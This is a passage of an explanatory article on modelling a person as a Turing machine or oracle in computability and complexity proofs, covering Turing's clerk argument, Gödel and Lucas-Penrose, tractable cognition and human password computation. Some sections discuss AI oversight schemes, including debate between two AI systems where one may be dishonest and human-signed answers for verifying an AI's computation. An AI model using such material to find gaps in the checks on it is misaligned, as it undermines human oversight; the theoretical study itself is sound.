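# Modelling a person as a Turing machine or an oracle: which computability and complexity results carry over

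## What does it mean to model a person as a Turing machine or an oracle?

Computability theory and complexity theory study which problems an algorithm can solve and how much time, memory or outside help it needs. Some theorems in both fields involve a person, such as a clerk who follows rules with pencil and paper, someone who answers an algorithm's questions, or a judge who decides which of two machines is right. To prove such theorems, researchers must represent the person as a mathematical object, usually a Turing machine or an oracle. In the machine model, the person is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with known rules and known limits on its resources. In the oracle model, the person is a black box that answers each question in one step and can be studied only through its answers.

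We can model a clerk who passes or refuses each line of an expense report as either a Turing machine or an oracle. In the machine model, we have the clerk's rule book (taxi fares under €40 pass, hotel bills need a receipt, and so on), so we can work out what the clerk will do with a line they have never seen, or prove that a certain kind of line will always fail. In the oracle model, we have no rule book, because the clerk relies on twenty years of experience that nobody has written down. We can show the clerk line 417 and get a yes or a no, but we learn nothing about line 418 unless we make some further assumption that connects the two lines.

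### Problems and machines

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "does this report contain the same receipt number twice?" Formally, it is the set of all inputs, coded as strings of symbols, for which the answer is yes. Difficulty is a property of the whole problem, and answering the question for one report, however long, does not solve the problem.

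A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head that sits over one cell, and a table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head gives the new state, the symbol to write, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. In symbols, the table is a function δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ × {−1, 0, 1}, where Q is the set of states and Σ the alphabet. For the clerk, the table is the rule book, the tape is the report plus any amount of scrap paper, and the state is the clerk's place in the procedure. The parts match because Alan Turing arrived at the machine in 1936 by breaking down what a human clerk does. Other mathematicians of the 1930s proposed quite different definitions of "computable", and all proved exactly equivalent to his, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability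 and Complexity* (2004).

Time is the number of steps, and memory is the number of cells the machine uses. A machine runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed power k such that it takes at most about n^k steps on every input of length n. Because the bound must hold for even the worst input of each length, a clerk who is quick with most reports but impossibly slow with one layout does not run in polynomial time. Comparing every line with every other to find duplicate receipts takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 lines. The number of comparisons is polynomial (roughly n²), and a laptop can do them easily, but a clerk making one comparison a second would need more than a year and a half, working nonstop. A method that tries every possible selection of lines needs 2^n rounds, which is impractical even for a computer at n = 100.

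Length means the number of symbols on the tape, which for a number can be far smaller than its value. A numeral of 60 binary digits can stand for more than the age of the universe in seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. A procedure that counts up to the number it is given therefore takes exponential time in the length of its input.

### The complexity classes

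A complexity class collects all the problems that some machine can solve within a given limit. Six of them matter here.

| Class | Which problems belong to it | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | Does any receipt number appear twice? |
| NP | a yes answer has a proof checkable in polynomial time | Do some of these receipts add up to exactly €3,120? |
| PSPACE | solvable in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the trapped car get out in the sliding-block game Rush Hour, on a board of any size? |
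| EXP | solvable in exponential time, 2 to the power of some polynomial in n | Can White force a win from this position, on a chessboard of any size? |
| NEXP | a yes answer has a proof checkable in exponential time | Can these patterned tiles, edges matching, cover a square floor of the stated width? |
| R | solvable by any algorithm that always halts | Will this spreadsheet macro stop within the stated number of steps? |

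The receipts question is called Subset Sum. If a colleague hands the clerk the right receipts, the clerk only has to add them up. Finding them unaided may mean trying a vast number of selections (60 receipts give more than 10^18). The floor question is the same situation on a larger scale. A width of 10^20 tiles takes one line to state, but the proof is the finished floor, which has 10^40 tiles. Running the macro and counting its steps answers the macro question. Without the step limit, the question becomes whether the macro ever stops. This is the halting problem, which is outside R because, as Turing proved, no algorithm solves it. The Rush Hour example comes from Esolang's *List of complexity classes*, which places the game among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

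The classes are nested as P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R, where ⊆ means that every problem in the first class is also in the second. All of these inclusions have proofs, mostly short ones. NP is in PSPACE because a machine can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE is in EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

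It is much harder to tell whether the classes differ. The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s and 1970s show that sufficiently more time always makes new problems solvable, which implies that P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP. A similar argument shows that R strictly contains NEXP. Most complexity theorists also believe that P ≠ NP, NP ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP. Nobody has proved any of these three, though at least one must be true because P ≠ EXP. A theorem that lifts a person from P to PSPACE therefore shows a gain only if those two classes differ, which is believed but not proved.

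News from the autumn of 2026 does not change this map. In October OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, which means it is among the hardest in NP. The task is to set a row of on/off switches so that they meet a long list of conditions. If the claims hold up, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the worst cases of 3-SAT take time exponential in the number of switches. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* names three complexity theorists who are helping to organise an independent review. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of 2^√n, which grows far more slowly than 2^n but eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported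 rumours of results too dangerous to publish in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The greatest worry was P versus NP, which was still an open question in early December.

Researchers compare problems by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a fast procedure turns every input for A into an input for B with the same answer. Suppose two travellers want to know whether they can split a pile of receipts into two halves of equal value. They can add up the receipts, halve the total, and ask the Subset Sum question with that half as the target. Any fast method for Subset Sum therefore gives a fast method for splitting piles, so if splitting piles is hard, Subset Sum is hard too. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Subset Sum is complete for NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving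 it would mean that P = NP.

### Oracle machines

The lecture handout for the University of Amsterdam's *Computational Complexity* describes an oracle machine as a Turing machine with a special tape, on which it writes a question, and a special query state. When the machine enters that state, the oracle's answer, rather than the rule table, determines whether it moves to a "yes" state or a "no" state, and it carries on from there. The exchange counts as a single step, whatever the oracle is. MathWorld's *Oracle* states that oracles need not be computable, so the oracle may even be an undecidable problem. A researcher can therefore treat a person as an oracle without taking a position on whether the mind is a computer.

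A single theorem can use both models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is about how a person might judge arguments between two AI systems. In it, the Turing machine represents a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle represents human judgement on particular questions that arise in following it. In the expense office, the instructions might be "go through the hotel bills and refuse the report if more than five are extravagant". Anybody can follow these except for deciding which bills are "extravagant", and for that the machine has to consult the clerk.

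Time, memory and the number of queries are measured separately. Suppose the final total on a 10,000-line report is wrong, and a clerk can tell whether any running total is right. A program asks the clerk about the total at line 5,000, and the answer shows whether to look for a mistake in the first half or the second. Fourteen such queries narrow the report down to one line. Beyond the report itself, the program needs to store only two line numbers. It uses more time, because each query has to include all the lines up to that point, and the whole search involves copying out between 10,000 and 140,000 lines. The clerk's work counts only as fourteen steps, although one of those steps may have taken the clerk a week. This is why papers that treat people as oracles try so hard to keep the number of queries down.

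### What a theorem may assume about the person

An oracle is of little use if nothing is known about it, since its answers might be noise. Every positive theorem therefore assumes a guarantee, meaning a property of the person's answers or resources that the proof needs, and six such guarantees recur.

- The clerk works within a time limit, usually polynomial in the length of the question. This is the typical guarantee of the machine model.
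- The clerk's answers are correct. Often this holds by definition: Brown-Cohen and colleagues speak of a "ground-truth oracle", and on that reading a line is proper because the clerk passes it.
- The clerk is consistent, and gives the same answer to the same question whenever it comes. An oracle in the standard sense is a fixed function, so it has this property from the start. A clerk who is stricter before lunch does not.
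- The clerk makes independent random errors, say one time in ten, with a fresh roll of the dice at every asking.
- The clerk is wrong on a small share of questions, say one in a hundred, and wrong about those every time. Nobody knows which they are.
- Nobody can forge the clerk's answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, have the oracle attach a digital signature to each question and answer, so that a third party can check what the clerk said without going back to the clerk.

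These cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A clerk who makes independent random errors is not consistent, and a consistent clerk may give the same wrong answer every time. A signature proves only where an answer came from, so a signed answer can still be wrong.

### Upper and lower bounds

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. The shortest tour could be no longer than that, so 855,597 was an upper bound on its length. By June other computations had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, a lower bound. According to Eurasia Review, the lower bound did not reach 855,597 until May 2004. Bounds in complexity theory work the same way, but they measure the time or memory an algorithm uses instead of the length of a trip. To prove an upper bound, you give a method and show that it never uses more than a certain amount.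 A lower bound is usually harder to prove because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

When the measure is the number of queries, though, lower bounds can be easy to prove. Suppose a program must determine whether all 10,000 lines are proper by asking the clerk, whose answers are always correct, about one line at a time. It can ask about every line, so 10,000 queries are enough. They are also necessary. If the program stops after 9,999 yeses, its answers are consistent with both a clerk who would pass the last line and one who would refuse it, so whatever the program concludes is wrong for one of them. This proof does not depend on how P versus NP is resolved.

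The number of queries needed to answer the same question changes with the guarantee about the clerk. If the program has the rule book, it needs no queries because it can apply the rules itself. If the clerk errs independently one time in ten, the program can ask about each line 29 times and take the majority answer. This takes 290,000 queries, and the chance that any of the 10,000 majorities is wrong is below one in 200. If the clerk is instead always wrong about some unknown hundred lines, no number of repeated queries can settle the question, because a single improper line could be among the hundred. The program can at most learn the number of proper lines to within a hundred.

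Chiesa and colleagues consider an AI system that has run a long computation, consulting a person many times, and must convince a verifier of the result. The verifier should use far less time and far fewer queries than the computation did. An earlier proof, on which they build, shows that this is impossible for computations in general. It becomes possible if a second AI system argues against the first and one of the two is honest, if the computation is robust, meaning that its output survives a small fraction of wrong answers, or if the person signs every answer, which is the only one of the three conditions that guarantees something about the person.

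A theorem about "the human" is therefore about everything that meets the guarantee. An upper bound holds for all of these oracles, but it may fail for a real clerk who falls short of the guarantee. A lower bound may fail even for a clerk who meets the guarantee, because its proof needs only some oracles that meet the guarantee and defeat every method, and the clerk may not be one of them. The impossibility proofs that Chiesa and colleagues discuss use an oracle whose answers are independent coin flips, and real clerks are more predictable than that. If nearly all of a clerk's refusals concern foreign hotel bills, a program that knows this can do better than the lower bound allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program uses a guarantee that the theorem left out.

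## Can a person compute anything that a Turing machine cannot?

The machine model represents a person as a Turing machine. If people could compute something that no Turing machine can, we could conclude little about people from the proof that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. Nearly all logicians accept Turing's 1936 argument that a person following fixed rules with pencil and paper can compute only what a Turing machine can. Whether a person thinking freely can compute more is still open, although several well-known arguments are meant to settle it.

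### The clerk of 1936

Turing (1936) used "computer" to mean a person who computes, and in section 9 of his paper he tried to describe everything such a person could do. He admitted that any argument on this subject must ultimately appeal to intuition, because "what a person can compute" is an everyday notion and a proof can only start from a definition. He therefore broke the person's work into steps so small that a reader would find little to object to.

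Turing began with the paper the clerk writes on. A child's arithmetic book has squares in rows and columns, but the clerk could do the same sums on one long strip of squares. Turing then set four limits on how the clerk works.

- The clerk uses finitely many symbols. If infinitely many had to fit into squares of the same size, some of them would look almost exactly alike. (Turing measured the difference between two symbols by the cost of moving the ink of one until it forms the other.) The clerk loses little by this, because strings of symbols can do the work of new ones, as digits do in long numbers.
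- The clerk sees at most B squares at once, for some fixed number B. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- The clerk has finitely many states of mind. Infinitely many would include some so close that the clerk would confuse them, and a clerk who needs a more complicated state of mind can write part of it down.
- The clerk's gaze moves at most L squares at a time, for some fixed number L.

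The last limit looks the easiest to break, since a clerk might jump straight to a distant square that carries a special mark. Turing replied that the machine can also observe a few distant squares if each is marked with a single symbol, but that recognising a long label takes a series of small steps. To find "Theorem 157767733443477" in a very long paper, for example, a reader has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil.

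In each step, the clerk either changes one symbol in view or looks at a new square nearby, and may also enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's current state of mind determine the next step.

The argument can be made without mentioning "states of mind", which some readers may distrust. A clerk can always stop work, forget all about it and come back later, provided they leave a note that explains how to go on. Turing imagined a clerk who does this after every step. The note and the tape together then determine the rest of the calculation.

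### How a machine copies the clerk, and the clerk a machine

To copy the clerk, Turing gave the machine one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind and let it scan the same B squares the clerk sees. Its rule table has an entry for each combination of a state and the symbols in view. For a clerk with 1,000 states of mind who knows 50 symbols and sees five squares at once, the table has 1,000 × 50^5 entries, or about 300 billion. The argument requires only that the table be finite. A machine that scans one square at a time can do the same work more slowly by visiting the five squares in turn and storing what it finds in its state.

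A Turing machine can therefore compute whatever a person can compute by following fixed rules, even if the person has unlimited paper and time. This conclusion is the Church-Turing thesis for human clerks. The American logician Alonzo Church had proposed an equivalent claim shortly before, using a different approach. The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem because the notion of what a person can compute by following fixed rules is informal. Still, a counterexample would have to be a clerk who breaks one of the four limits.

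The converse, that a person can compute anything a Turing machine can, is easier to show. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and an eraser, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can run any other machine's rule table. In 1952 he did something similar, playing a game of chess against Alick Glennie by working through a chess program by hand. A person working this way can therefore compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, though the person may need far longer.

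### Gandy's and Sieg's conditions

Turing's argument covers a clerk who changes one symbol at a time. His student Robin Gandy pointed out in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980) that it does not obviously cover a machine that changes many parts at once, such as a grid of cells that all update together. Gandy set out four conditions for discrete, deterministic machines. Three concern how the machine's states are built from parts. The fourth, which he called local causation, requires that what happens to a part depends only on the parts near it, because effects travel at a finite speed. He proved that any device that meets all four conditions can compute only what a Turing machine can. He also showed that weakening the conditions in almost any way allows devices that can compute any function.

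Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, turned Turing's limits on a human clerk into axioms. Boundedness puts a fixed limit on how many configurations the clerk can recognise at once and how many internal states the clerk can have. Locality means that the clerk changes only what is in view and shifts attention only a bounded distance. The present configuration must also determine the next. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can imitate anything that satisfies these axioms. The argument still relies on intuition about whether a real clerk satisfies them, but a sceptic now has to say which axiom a real clerk breaks.

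Gödel thought a person could. In a note from 1972 he objected that a mind develops, so although it has finitely many states at any moment, the number might grow without limit over its life. This does not refute Turing's 1936 argument, because the clerk in that argument follows rules fixed in advance. It does show that Turing's theorem limits only what one method can compute, not the invention of new methods. Turing had seen this too. In the same section he described a sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute, but allowed that people might work out as many of its digits as they liked, so long as they kept finding essentially new methods.

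### Intuition and the 1939 oracle

Any argument that people can compute something a Turing machine cannot has to start from such invention, and most versions start from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can list all the theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true arithmetical statement. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

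One remedy is to add the missing statement as an axiom. Call the first system L₀, and let L₁ be L₀ plus the axiom "L₀ is consistent", L₂ be L₁ plus "L₁ is consistent", and so on. The system L_ω contains the axioms of all these systems, where ω is the first ordinal (a number for counting positions) after all the finite ones. L_(ω+1) then adds the axiom that L_ω is consistent. To write down an axiom about L_ω, a person must describe it finitely, with a program that lists the stages below it. Such a program is a notation for the ordinal. Turing studied these sequences in his doctoral work, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines his "ordinal logic" as a uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each notation.

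Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), proved that the remedy works for statements of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a machine can carry out the test on any given number. If such a statement is true, some notation gives a system that proves it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form, and so does "this machine never halts".

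The proof's trick is a recipe that tests the even numbers one by one while it lists the stages. As long as the numbers pass, it lists the correct stages L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on. If a number fails, it instead lists a system whose axioms include that system's own consistency.

1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, no number fails, and the recipe is a genuine notation for ω.
2. If the conjecture is false, the recipe brings in the rogue system. By Gödel's second result, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so everything built from this recipe is inconsistent.
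3. L₀ is strong enough to carry out step 2. It therefore proves "if the conjecture is false, the system from this recipe is inconsistent".
4. The next stage up has the axiom "the system from this recipe is consistent". With step 3, the conjecture follows at once.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, stage ω+1 therefore contains a proof of it. But nobody should trust that stage without knowing that the recipe is genuine, and the recipe is genuine exactly when the conjecture is true. Turing called this completeness theorem "of no value" for finding proofs.

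No machine can pick out the genuine notations either. If a program could, it would also solve the halting problem. For any machine, we could build the recipe from the statement "this machine never halts" and run the program to check whether the recipe is genuine. From the result, we could determine whether the machine halts.

Turing assigned the choice of notations to "intuition", meaning spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning. He attributed the rest of mathematics to "ingenuity", which a search through all possible proofs can replace. A person whose intuition always picked genuine notations would exceed every Turing machine. But Turing said only that intuitive judgements are often correct, and his theorem gives no reason to think anyone's intuition is faultless. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the 1939 results equivocal and suspects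 that they disappointed Turing. In 1962, the logician Solomon Feferman reached every true statement of arithmetic by adding stronger axioms at each stage, but his method faces the same difficulty about choosing notations.

The oracle comes from the same paper. Turing imagined an unspecified means of deciding statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that…", and said only that it could not be a machine. According to the biographical essay *Alan Turing*, this oracle is far too powerful to represent human intuition, since it could tell at once whether any given machine will print figures forever, which no human being could do. The oracle does not end incompleteness either. Turing repeated his 1936 argument for machines equipped with it and found a problem that they cannot solve. Later work that treats a person as an oracle keeps only the idea of getting an answer to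 a query in one step.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel concluded from his theorems that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof can ever decide.

The argument assumes an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and proves only true things. Suppose a machine could list everything this mathematician can ever prove. The list would be the output of a consistent formal system, so by Gödel's theorem some true statement about whole numbers is missing from it. The mathematician can't prove that statement, because it is not on the list, and can't refute it, because it is true. No human means can therefore decide it. If no machine can produce the list, the first half of the disjunction holds.

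Gödel hoped and believed that no machine could match the human mind in mathematics, but he claimed to have proved only that either this is true or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. Concluding that the first is true requires a reason to reject the second, and he had no proof that the second is false.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that a person can do something no Turing machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It goes as follows.

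1. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly those arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician knows that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, a particular statement G is true and F does not prove it.
4. The mathematician can follow the proof of step 3 and, together with step 2, can prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1. Since F could have been any formal system, no Turing machine matches the mathematician.

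Step 3 is a theorem and step 5 follows from the others, but step 2 is a problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), a year before Lucas's paper. Gödel's theorem lets the mathematician prove "if F is consistent, then G", but F can prove that as well. To prove more than F can, the mathematician must establish that F is consistent, and nobody has shown that a person could do this for the system that describes their own reasoning. Feferman made the same objection to Penrose's argument and also corrected its logic.

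Assuming that a formal system is consistent may be harmless when the system is small. Most mathematicians are sure that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they can accept statements that those axioms cannot prove. This shows only that the axioms do not capture everything a mathematician can prove. A system that did capture everything one person could ever prove might run to millions of pages, with no visible sign of whether it contained a contradiction. Confidence is a poor guide to consistency even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his account of arithmetic on a handful of laws that he took to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

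In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried a version in which the mathematician reasons from the supposition "I am F" without inspecting F. The mathematician must still be certain that their own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this certainty alone produces the contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Arguments of this kind have never been as widely accepted as the proof of the halting problem. Rapaport concludes in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that there is no known logical reason why cognition should not be computable.

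A narrower result still holds. If a person is a consistent Turing machine, they can't both know which machine they are and prove that it is consistent. This is compatible with the machine model, which requires a researcher to have the person's rule book but doesn't require the person to prove it consistent.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks, which are made of simple units whose connections have numerical strengths called weights. If the weights are fractions, these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute. If the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, then for every problem there is a network that decides it in exponential time. For example, the digits of a single weight could store the answers to the halting problem, with the thousandth digit recording whether the thousandth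 machine halts, and the network would only have to read off the right digit.

If brains work like neural networks with unlimited-precision weights, people might exceed Turing machines. But such a network can give an uncomputable answer only if that answer is in its weights from the start. The precision required is also a physical problem. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a run of t steps depends on only about the first t digits of each weight, so a thousand steps may need weights that are correct to a thousand digits, while the best atomic clocks are accurate to fewer than twenty. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen also proved in 1998 that common kinds of noise reduce such networks to machines with a fixed, finite memory, which are weaker than Turing machines.

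### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use self-reference, as Gödel and Turing did, to ask a more modest question, whether an AI system can match human reasoning while people also rely on it never to be wrong. They define three properties for a system that receives a problem and either answers it or replies "don't know".

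- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof or on testing, and it may be mistaken.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A 2025 preprint proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and at human level all at once. Its main example is program verification, in which the system must decide whether a given program halts on every input. Let A be a system that always gives a verdict or abstains within a finite time. Consider a short program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A's verdict is "halts", and otherwise stops at once. Either verdict would be false, so an accurate A must abstain, and the program then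 halts. A person who trusts A can prove in three lines that it halts.

In this simple version, trusting A only saves time, because anyone can run A, see it abstain, and conclude that the program halts. Trust matters more in the full proof, which allows A to be random or to run for ever. The program in that proof receives another program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. If the record is valid and ends in "halts", the program runs P on this same input and returns a different result. Otherwise it returns 0. To prove that this program halts on every input, a person needs to know that every "halts" verdict A could give is true, which follows from the assumption that A is accurate. Now suppose A returned "halts" for this program. If the program were given its own text and the record of that verdict, it would have to return a result different from the one it returns. That is impossible,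 so it would run for ever and the verdict would be false.

The person and the system A therefore differ in their position relative to the program, whose behaviour depends only on A's verdict. The person may assume that A is accurate and, on that assumption, declare that the program halts. If A did the same, it would stop being accurate.

The result also has a time-limited version. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps. The length of the proof that it does not halt in that time doesn't depend on T, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. They extend the theorem to planning, to finding paths in networks, and to checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. The theorem also holds for a weaker form of accuracy, in which the system gives probabilities that may be off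 by 0.25. For any such system that always stops, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system must always abstain.

None of this requires a person to compute more than a Turing machine can, and Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their claim from Lucas's and Penrose's. A second machine that only prints "halts" is right about A's problem program. The same construction works against a person. If a clerk works from a rule book, someone can write a program that follows the rule book, loops forever if the clerk's verdict on the program would be "halts", and otherwise stops. An accurate clerk must abstain on this program, but a colleague who trusts the clerk can say correctly that it halts. Retraining A to handle its own problem program doesn't help, because the new system has a problem program of its own.

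The comparison with human reasoning depends on what counts as a human solution. The person's proof has "A is accurate" as a premise, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept it as a proof because they define trust as making that assumption. A reader who requires human solutions to avoid such premises can reject the comparison and still accept the limit on A. Lucas's argument requires people to know that the system describing them is consistent, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan's requires them only to assume that a different system is accurate. A Turing machine can have that assumption among its axioms.

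## What running-time limit should the model give a person?

Most theorems in the machine model limit the person to polynomial time. This suits the proofs, but it is hard to say what it means for a real person, because polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows as inputs become arbitrarily long, and an eighty-year life lasts only about 2.5 billion seconds.

In 2020 AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger assumed in a set of proofs that a person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that he could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P. In a satisfiability puzzle, a person must set on/off switches so that every condition, called a clause, is met. If each of nine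 clauses can be met by any of three switch settings, there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 ways to pick one setting per clause, and a person who drops each attempt at the first clash will usually need only a few attempts. A trillion multiplications at one a second would take more than 31,000 years.

Shah added that puzzles with fewer than ten clauses are technically in P. Any finite collection of questions is too, because a program can store all the answers in a table and look them up. By that standard, all the questions a particular person will ever be asked are easy. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes combinatoric tractability, which concerns how time grows with the material, from real-time tractability, which concerns whether the work finishes soon enough for the task.

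Hubinger's assumption also combines two claims, that people can solve nothing outside P and that they can solve everything in P. Many cognitive scientists have argued for something close to the first claim. Shah's example of a trillion numbers shows that the second is false for any actual person.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Suppose a psychologist proposes that people choose the explanation that best fits everything they believe. If finding the best fit takes exponential time, the proposal cannot describe what people do in a second or two with thousands of beliefs. The tractable cognition thesis generalises this argument. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) defines it as the claim that a computational model of a mental ability has to be tractable, on some reasonable understanding of that word.

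The philosopher Marcello Frixione, among others, took "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) applies the same test to models of human capabilities, so it excludes any capability for which researchers know only exponential-time methods. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that this test is too strict. Many NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP) become easy when one feature of the input is small, and a theory that relies on that feature being small may be true.

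Her alternative uses fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the length of the input, k is the chosen feature, called the parameter, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast.

For example, a clerk in the expense office may find that some receipts contradict each other, such as two for dinners in Lisbon and Oslo on the same evening. The clerk wants to know whether striking out at most k receipts would remove every contradiction. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

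Suppose the report has 1,000 receipts, k is 2, and the contradictions are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. Trying every pair would take 499,500 attempts, but the clerk can search far less by using the fact that at least one receipt in each contradiction must be removed.

1. The clerk starts with A–B and supposes that A goes. The next contradiction is B–C. Striking B as well leaves C–D and D–E, and striking C instead leaves D–E, so both attempts fail.
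2. The clerk goes back and supposes that B goes. The next contradiction is C–D. Striking C leaves D–E, but striking D leaves nothing. The answer is yes, with B and D.

The clerk tried four combinations, and would have tried at most four even with a million receipts. In general there are at most 2^k combinations, and each takes a pass through the list of contradictions. With k = 3 and 1,000 receipts, the clerk tries at most eight combinations instead of 166 million selections. With k = 40, there may be more than a trillion combinations, which makes the method useless to a person. Trying every selection isn't fixed-parameter tractable, because it takes about n^k steps and the exponent grows with k.

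On van Rooij's version of the thesis, people can therefore solve NP-hard problems when the parameter is small. Psychologists can test this, because a theory on which a kind of reasoning takes 2^k steps predicts that people will do well with long inputs and badly with large k. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) applies this approach to how people work out what others believe. It reports that cognitive scientists generally agree that intractability counts against a model, but not on what to do about it.

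Van Rooij has answered several objections to the thesis.

- The brain is not a Turing machine. She replies that this matters little, because realistic kinds of computer can imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. An exponential-time problem stays exponential on all of them. (Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems.)
- The brain does many things at once. Parallel work divides the time by at most the number of parts working. If all 86 billion neurons in a brain shared a search through 2^n possibilities perfectly, they could handle inputs only about 36 symbols longer than a single neuron could in the same time.
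- People use shortcuts and settle for rough answers. In that case, the theory should describe what the shortcut computes, and that has to be tractable. Many NP-hard problems are also NP-hard to solve approximately.
- Everyday inputs are small, or the hard cases are rare. Van Rooij accepts that this may be so, but asks the theorist to state which inputs people face and to show that the problem is easy on those.

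The last reply is a good rule for building theories, but we can't use it to work out what one person can do in an afternoon. A fixed-parameter bound still describes only how the number of steps grows. A method that takes 2^k × n^100 steps meets the bound, but nobody could carry it out even for n = 2.

### Counting steps in the head

In *The Complexity of Human Computation*, Blum and Vempala (2017) count exact steps instead of comparing growth rates. They study what people can compute without pencil or paper, where inputs are so short that an exponential-time method can take fewer steps than a polynomial-time one. For x between 0 and 25, the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10). Similarly, the easiest way for a person to check whether 91 is prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. This method takes exponential time in the number of digits, but for 91 it is far less work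 than the known polynomial-time test.

Their model of a person is a Turing machine with two memories in place of the tape. Long-term memory has no fixed size. It is quick to read but slow to write, and an item stays there only if the person rehearses it at intervals that keep doubling. Short-term memory is fast and holds two or three "chunks", each of which points to an item such as a digit, a word or a picture. The person reads the input from left to right, one symbol at a time, and can jump back to the beginning but can't move back a single symbol.

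Blum and Vempala count steps for each use of memory or attention. Moving to the next letter counts as 1 step, and so does looking up a letter in a memorised table. Adding two digits and keeping only the last digit of the sum counts as 1 step if the sum is below ten and 2 steps if it is ten or more, since the person then has to produce an extra digit.

They apply the model mainly to passwords. The person memorises a secret key and a public recipe, then uses them to work out each website's password from the site's name. A usable scheme takes at most ten minutes to learn, two hours to prepare (including a lifetime of rehearsals) and one minute per password.

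A scheme of this kind has a key with two parts: a table that gives every letter a random digit, and a second table that shuffles the ten digits. For the first letter, the person looks up its digit and applies the shuffle to it. For each later letter, they add its digit to the last digit of the password so far and apply the shuffle to the final digit of the sum. Here is the password for a site called RAIL, if the shuffle turns 2 into 9, 4 into 5 and 8 into 6.

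| Letter | Its digit | Sum with the last password digit | After the shuffle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | none | 5 | 3 |
| A | 9 | 5 + 9 = 14, keep 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I | 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 | 4 |
| L | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12, keep 2 | 9 | 5 |

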